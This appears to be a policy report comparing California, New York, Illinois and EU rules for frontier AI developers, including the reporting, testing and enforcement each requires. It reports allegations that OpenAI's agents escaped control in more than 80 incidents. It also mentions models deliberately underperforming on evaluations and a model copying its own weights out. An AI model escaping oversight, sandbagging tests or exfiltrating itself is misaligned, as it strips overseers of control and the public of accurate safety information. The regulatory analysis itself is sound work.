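The caption of Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law, but not SB 53's penalty clause. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Much of this resembles what SB 53 forbids, which is making misleading statements about managing catastrophic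 risk and failing to follow a framework. But under the older laws, Bonta does not have to show that the risk met SB 53's definition of catastrophic.

The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In the public-nuisance claim, he alleges that the company's testing is a continuing danger to the public and asks the court to end that danger.

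The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of the more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 in total, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But courts can count violations in other ways. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California judge counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications as separate violations, at $1,250 each. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million of the penalties. If a judge counted OpenAI's misleading statements by the number of customers they reached, the penalties could be very large.

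Investigators have obtained only part of the information they sought. OpenAI told them about the 80 incidents, though it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. SB 53's reporting rules had not brought the larger number to light. But the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta sued without the detailed incident records he had asked for, and his lawyers will now have to seek them through the court.

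OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on whether the company's safety claims were misleading or its testing was a nuisance.

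California has announced no penalty or settlement under SB 53. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that Bonta's office is still monitoring developers' compliance with the act. The threat of a suit may have kept developers' public documents more accurate, so one year without penalties does not show that the penalty clause is useless. But in the most serious case so far, the attorney general chose a general business law over SB 53, which California wrote for frontier AI.

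### New York's RAISE Act

Singer and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as elements of all three states' laws.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each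 later one. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of discovering it, while California allows 15 days. A developer that operates in both states will probably prepare its account for the earlier deadline, so New York's rule may in practice determine the timing of reports to California too. Reports prepared that quickly will contain more guesses and need more corrections.

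The act also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office must publish annual reports and can write rules. It could, for instance, specify what a useful disclosure contains without waiting for the legislature to amend the law. In California, SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to make rules for developers.

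The attorney general still has to go to court for the act's main penalties, and can sue large frontier developers for failing to make required reports or for making false statements. As in California, the attorney general also has powers under a general law. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows the attorney general to subpoena a business suspected of repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, and to ask a court for restitution and an order to stop. A New York case over misleading safety claims could therefore proceed much like Bonta's suit against OpenAI.

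### Illinois SB 315

Illinois has stricter requirements for outside checks than California or New York. Its law, SB 315, requires third-party audits of the large developers it covers, a duty that California's legislature dropped from SB 53.

An audit could make an attorney general's work much easier. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a nonprofit had only OpenAI's public documents to compare. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the company had run the tests and installed the safeguards it promised, and could ask about ambiguous wording before a release. If the company later broke the law, the attorney general could start from the auditor's findings rather than press reports.

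The value of those findings depends on the auditor's independence and access. Audit firms that rely on a few AI developers for their income have a reason to avoid offending them. Mandatory audits are also better at checking whether a developer follows its framework than whether the framework is good. If the framework is vague, an honest auditor can confirm that the developer followed it without telling the public much.

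The Illinois attorney general can also use the state's general consumer-protection statute, the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act. It allows him to issue subpoenas and ask a court to stop deceptive conduct, so he too can investigate a developer's public safety claims without relying on the frontier AI law alone.

### California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced two bills that would give the state far more direct control over frontier developers. Bonta is sponsoring both, along with the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project. According to *RTFB*, a close reading of both texts by Mowshowitz (2026), the bills carry out the recommendations the Newsom administration published in November and in places go beyond them.

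AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would rewrite SB 53. In her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), the bill's author explains that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about those incidents therefore comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. Her bill would change the law as follows:

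| | SB 53 now | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for a large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
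| Risk assessment | As the developer's framework provides | Required before internal use and before release |
| Outside evaluation | Developer describes its approach | Evaluators assigned by the state work inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | Office of Emergency Services can issue emergency orders |

The lower compute threshold would match the EU's figure. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, like the 400-billion-parameter example in the background section, is outside SB 53 but would come under AB 1. The spending test would also move a well-funded laboratory into the upper tier even if it has hardly any revenue because it has not released a product.

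Under AB 1, the Office of Emergency Services would receive reports and could also order a developer to suspend the training, use or release of a model, as Newsweek reported in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Today, an attorney general who wants to stop a dangerous experiment has to persuade a judge with whatever evidence the company has handed over. An emergency order could come sooner, and the embedded evaluators could supply evidence for it. But officials might stop a valuable project because of a false alarm. The office would need staff who can tell a serious loss of control from an ordinary software failure, but AI companies pay such people very well.

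AB 1 would also strengthen whistleblower protection and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems.

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, concerns the speed of AI development. It would require developers to publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing resources among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. According to Newsweek, the Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing resources a company devotes to frontier research, require it to use a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay its internal use of models that automate AI research.

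The argument for SB 27 rests on competition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who appeared with Becker and Bonta at the bill's launch, told reporters that companies neglect basic safety practices because none of them is willing to fall behind, according to White. A limit on all of them would reduce that pressure. But shares of computing power are hard to regulate. A company could label an experiment that improves both safety and capability as safety work, or expand its customer business so that the same research used a smaller share of its computing power. Mowshowitz, who also supports this bill, expects "some very good objections to its key provisions" and says that a year ago he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation to endorse it.

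Both bills are still proposals. The legislature begins its main work on them on 4 January 2027, and if they pass, Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them. Congress could also preempt parts of them.

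## The EU AI Act: which models are covered and what must be tested

Two of AB 1's proposals, a lower compute threshold and mandatory risk assessments before release, are already law in the European Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) regulates the general-purpose models that many of these products run on. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025.

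The Act's articles on general-purpose AI models are short, and two longer documents from July 2025 explain how to apply them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which models and companies the articles cover. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request, describes measures developers can take to comply. Neither document is binding by itself. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so ignoring them is risky for developers.

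### Two tiers of model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model with one billion parameters reaches that figure after about 17 trillion training tokens, by the formula in the background section.

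The guidelines allow exceptions above and below the threshold of 10^23 operations. In one of their examples, a model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and generates text, but it is not a general-purpose model because it can do only one narrow job. A model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if it is broadly capable.

The upper tier consists of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations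 is presumed to have them. In early 2025 the European Commission cited an estimate that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros.

The Commission treats "most advanced" as relative to the leading models of the time. As those models improve, an older model can stop meeting the definition even though its training compute still exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. It can do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

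The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*) lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data and computation, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

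This power addresses part of Newsom's objection to compute thresholds. For example, a company might train a model on the outputs of a much stronger one, using far fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission could still place that model in the upper tier based on its benchmark results.

### Notifying the Commission and rebutting the presumption

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will pass that threshold. Developers usually learn this before the model passes it, because they allocate chips and choose a model's size before a large training run. The guidelines therefore expect them to estimate the total before the run starts. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the background section, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of settling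 on its training plan. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it.

A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting operations. If it plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and later decides to add 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the new total is 1.1 × 10^25. The two weeks start when it makes that decision.

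A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and does not belong in the upper tier. The most promising argument is that the model is much weaker than the leading ones, perhaps because the developer used its computation inefficiently. The developer has to prove this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture and training data.

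The Commission's position is that a capable model still poses a risk when it has safeguards, and that the developer must keep managing that risk. This rule is sensible because safeguards can fail, and because a developer could otherwise escape the duty to test its safeguards just by claiming that they work.

The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model leaves the upper tier from the date the developer hears of the decision, and the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject it, the developer can see a draft decision and respond first. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a developer whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The same article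 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of upper-tier models while protecting trade secrets.

### Updates, older models and placing on the market

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run and includes everything its developer later does with it, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and updates after release. Updated versions therefore count as the same model, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues after launch for as long as that model exists.

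This broad definition of a model may have an unintended effect on deadlines. Developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to a client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Suppose a company released a model in May 2025 and has since made it far more capable with new reinforcement learning. It could argue that the later deadline still applies because the guidelines treat the upgraded version as the same model. The Commission has good reason to resist this argument, which would delay the rules for some very capable systems, but its own definition gives the argument some support.

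Most of the duties depend on whether a developer places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Free downloads and paid access through a programming interface both count, wherever the developer is based. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a model that its developer has not released.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

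The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that a company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

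For the 3.6 × 10^25 model, a third of the original computation is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough to train the network on another five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take only 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or 0.02% of that threshold. If the modifier cannot find out how much computation the original took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for upper-tier models and a third of 10^23 for others.

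The rule exempts thousands of ordinary businesses, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes risk. A short fine-tuning run can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A company that does this will rarely reach the one-third threshold, and the original developer may not know about it.

A modifier that exceeds the threshold must document only its changes and the data it added. But if the original model was in the upper tier, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and runs a reference site about the Act.

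### Open models

Developers of open models in the lower tier are exempt from most documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information about its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and may not make money from the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or if, in exchange for access, it collects users' personal data for any purpose other than security.

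Open models in the upper tier get no exemption. Their developers cannot recall the weights after publishing them, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so tests before release matter more for these models than for those a company runs on its own servers.

### What every developer must document

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* sets out four duties for every developer of a general-purpose model. The first is to keep technical documentation about how it trained and tested the model, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain, such as the number of parameters, the origin of the training data, the training compute and the energy used. Developers of upper-tier models must also include their evaluation results and a description of any adversarial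 testing.

Developers must give companies that build products on the model a separate set of documents, which explain its abilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own duties under the Act. For example, a hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's model needs to know what kinds of input the model accepts and where it tends to fail.

Every developer must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's template for the summary covers the main data sources, including a list of the most heavily used internet domains. The summary is the only document that Article 53 requires a developer to publish, and it does not cover safety.

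Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open models in the lower tier do not need a representative.

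### The four duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four more duties for upper-tier models. In the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 55*, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use;
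- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The first two duties differ most from SB 53, because the EU requires testing regardless of what the company has promised. The Act also requires the developer to reduce the risks it finds. But Article 55 does not name a test, set a passing score, or define "adequate" cybersecurity.

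The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, so if a chatbot's encouragement contributed to one user's suicide, the developer of an upper-tier model could have to report it to the EU. SB 53 would ordinarily not require a report, because one death is far below its threshold for catastrophic harm.

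The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad and its limits unclear. The definition also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, but Article 55 applies to model developers, who may not learn what happens in products built by other companies. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but it covers makers of high-risk AI systems and not the duty in Article 55. The Code of Practice contains the most detailed instructions for model developers.

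### How the Code of Practice works

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters help any developer comply with Article 53. The third, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to upper-tier models and turns the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments.

A signatory must first write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework describes how and when the company will assess and reduce systemic risks. During development, the company runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time training compute doubles, and it completes a full assessment before release.

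The next step is to identify the risks. Signatories must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including making it easier for someone to carry out an attack;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large or sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

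The first three resemble the harms in SB 53, but California's law has no counterpart to harmful manipulation. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, and take any it finds through the remaining steps.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur and gathers evidence about how likely and severe it would be. Some of this evidence, such as expert interviews and records of past incidents, is not specific to the model, and the rest comes from model evaluations. The Code accepts many evaluation methods, including question sets, simulated tasks, adversarial testing and studies that compare how well people perform tasks if they use the model and if they do not. It also calls for some open-ended testing, because a fixed list of questions finds only the problems that its writers expected.

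The Code's appendix on evaluations addresses the weakness of negative results described in the background section. Testers must try to draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could with similar tools and effort, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They also need adequate access, information, computing power and time. The appendix suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, which is far longer than some outside testers have had.

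The company then compares the results with its risk tiers. It must define measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what would count as the next serious step. The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead and must either add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withdraw the model.

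The developer still chooses the tiers and decides what is acceptable, much as in California, but the Code is stricter about how it justifies those decisions. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, a law firm's analysis, emphasizes that a developer must be able to show why the risks are acceptable, given the level of each risk and the safeguards against it. The AI Office can read the company's full justification and challenge it.

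Under a separate security commitment, a signatory names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and outside criminal groups, and protects the model's weights against them. It can stop protecting the weights once it has published or securely deleted them. The commitment does not cover a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since thieves would gain little by stealing it.

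### The Model Report and incident deadlines

The signatory records its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it must submit to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report describes how the company identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. It also includes sample inputs and outputs from the evaluations, any available reports by outside evaluators, and the company's argument for releasing the model. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version.

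The AI Office does not approve the report, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply before release. The developer sends an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is about to replace it, or it is no riskier than a model already shown to be acceptable.

After release, the signatory has to watch for new risks and report serious incidents. Its first report is due within a set number of days, which depends on the harm:

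| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

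The reporting period starts on the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. If the problem continues, the developer sends further reports at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

The 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines follow those that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk AI systems. The five-day category comes from the Code and covers the theft of model weights even when nobody is hurt. SB 53 ordinarily doesn't require developers to report such thefts.

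### What the public sees

The EU regime sends far more information to the regulator than to the public. For a signatory with an upper-tier model, the documents divide as follows:

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Notification that the model passes 10^25 operations | Yes | No, but the Commission must publish a list of models |
| Technical documentation | On request | No |
| Documents for companies building on the model | On request | No |
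| Training-data summary | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework | In full | Summary, if needed |
| Model Report | In full | Summary, if needed |
| Serious-incident reports | Yes | No |

Under the Code, a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Article 55 does not require it to publish any safety document. California is stricter about publication. An outside researcher who wants to know how a model performed in a biology test may therefore find the answer in a document that California required, even if the AI Office holds a much fuller account.

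### The dispute over outside evaluation

The Code requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test an upper-tier model, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators must understand the risk in question, have experience testing models, and be able to keep information secure. Signatories are exempt from this requirement in two situations.

It does not need them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. To use this exception, the company must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, creates no new risk scenarios, and has no other known difference that would increase the risk. The exception suits smaller or cheaper versions of existing products and will rarely apply to a company's most powerful new model.

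The other exception is for a company that has looked for suitable evaluators and failed to find any. It must have started its search early, for example with a public call that stayed open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organizations can test for biological or nuclear risks, so this exception may well matter. A company could abuse it by offering poor pay or unattractive terms, but it would have to explain the missing evaluation in its Model Report.

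After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement, like outside testing before release, does not apply to a model that is similarly safe or safer.

CSIS describes outside evaluation as controversial in both Europe and the American states, and notes that the AI Act itself does not require it. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025 on broader grounds. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the Act.

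The Act's text supports the objection. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not specify who should do it, and a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, mentions "internal or independent external testing". Annex XI likewise refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing. Other parts of the Code also have no direct equivalent in the Act. For instance, the Act does not mention Model Reports, and its definition of a serious incident does not list the theft of weights.

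The Code is optional, so it can recommend more than the legal minimum without changing the law. According to the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter issued a statement calling the Code a voluntary tool and the chapter "a way of complying" with some of the Act's duties. Article 55 also requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the Code's supporters can argue that this now includes outside testing, since several leading developers already commission it. A duty limited to the methods the Act spells out would soon be out of date.

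This reply is convincing as long as the Commission treats alternatives to the Code fairly. If officials took every departure from the Code as a sign of a breach, outside evaluation would become compulsory in practice, although legislators chose not to require it.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission (2025) began publishing a list of signatories in August 2025. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Google signed but warned at the time that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No major Chinese developer appeared on that first list.

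Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and are implementing it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). Meta's refusal to sign therefore left it in a small minority among the large Western companies, but did not exempt any of its models from the Act.

A developer that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains the differences. For example, a company might explain that it uses a separate internal team instead of outside evaluators, and give evidence that the team can find serious problems and stop a release. The guidelines also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to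 their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. Once the EU publishes harmonised technical standards for these duties, developers will be able to follow those instead.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not extend the deadlines for general-purpose models. The 10^25 threshold, the documentation duties and the four duties of Article 55 are unchanged.

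In the chapter on general-purpose models, the Omnibus rewrote one paragraph, Article 56(6). The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and give it general validity throughout the EU. It must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its conclusion. The Commission had already found the Code adequate in August 2025 without using the formal procedure.

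The Omnibus also helps clarify the legal effect of signing the Code. A recital states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so regulators do not have to assume that signatories comply with the Act. Under Article 55, only harmonised standards create that presumption. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had previously explained that the Code did so too. A signatory can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, which gives it a recognized method and usually shortens its discussions with the AI Office. But if its evaluations are poor, signing the Code will not prevent the Commission from finding that it broke the law.

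## The EU AI Office's powers and first enforcement steps

Nobody could enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models during their first year. The AI Office could discuss compliance with developers but could not compel them to answer. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers and to restrict their models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

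### How a case can start

The AI Office can act on its own initiative, but outsiders can also prompt it to act. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the Scientific Panel can send the office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the upper tier. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use its investigative powers, but it does not have to.

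At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means 31 votes. If five specialists in biological weapons saw a danger in a new model, they would have to convince 26 colleagues, many of them from other fields.

The AI Office also runs three reporting channels, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as confidential. Any person or business can use the complaint tool to report AI systems the office supervises, such as a chatbot a developer has built on its own model. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report that model's developer through a separate channel. If such a company's formal complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must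 hear the company's views before closing the proceedings.

The third channel is a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers. Using it may be risky for employees in California, where several of the largest developers are based, because SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover reports to foreign regulators. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors as well as employees, but it takes effect through member states' national laws, which a tester in San Francisco might find hard to use against an American employer.

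### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and company staff discuss how the company assesses and reduces risk. In an FAQ, the European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". Wilson Sonsini notes that they may intensify now that the office can use formal powers if they fail.

The first formal power is to request information. *Article 91* allows European Commission officials to demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. Officials must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what they want, set a deadline, and warn the developer about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

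The Commission can fine a developer for giving the AI Office a false answer. For example, if a developer said that outside evaluators had 20 days with a model when they had three, the Commission could fine it for that answer even if the evaluation met the Act's requirements.

### Testing the model

The Commission can also test a model, since documents may not show whether it is dangerous. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has requested is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks from an upper-tier model, in particular after a qualified alert. It must consult the AI Board first.

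The Act mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. Under the European Commission's much more detailed procedural regulation, officials can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. They can have every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The regulation also lets the Commission prevent some ways of obstructing a test. The Commission can set minimum speeds for the model, because a developer could grant access but make the model so slow that evaluators ran out of time. It can also order the developer to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could see which risks they were investigating and perhaps train the model to do well on their questions.

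The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the Scientific Panel. When judging their independence, it must consider any shared ownership or staff and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. If the developer refuses access to the model, the Commission can fine it for the refusal alone.

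### Orders to reduce risk or withdraw a model

*Article 93* lists three measures that the European Commission can request. These requests are effectively binding because the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

- It can tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorized representatives.
- It can require steps to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level.
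- It can have the developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The first measure does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to test upper-tier models and reduce their risks. So the Commission apparently could not use that measure to order a developer to run adversarial tests it had skipped. It could fine the developer for the breach, or evaluate the model and then require safeguards if the results were alarming enough.

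Restriction, withdrawal and recall are the most severe measures. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that they were for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). They would work well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the company can cut off European customers, but a recall would have little effect on an open model that people have already downloaded.

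A developer of an upper-tier model can try to avoid an order by offering commitments during a dialogue with the AI Office. For example, it might promise to delay a feature until outside evaluators have tested it. The Commission can make such promises binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

In urgent cases, the procedural regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. A developer might challenge this power in court, since the Act's articles on evaluations, measures and fines do not mention interim measures and the Commission wrote the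 regulation itself. The Commission could reply that legislators had already given it the greater power to withdraw a model.

### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

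*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine developers for breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or denying it access to a model. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake that a careful company could have made should not lead to a fine. When setting the amount, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made, including under the Code of Practice.

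Article 101 also refers to periodic penalty payments, which in other EU laws typically build up each day until a company complies, but it does not set a rate for them or clearly authorize them. A developer that refused to hand over a model might therefore face a single fine, which a very rich company could choose to pay.

### The developer's rights and the EU courts

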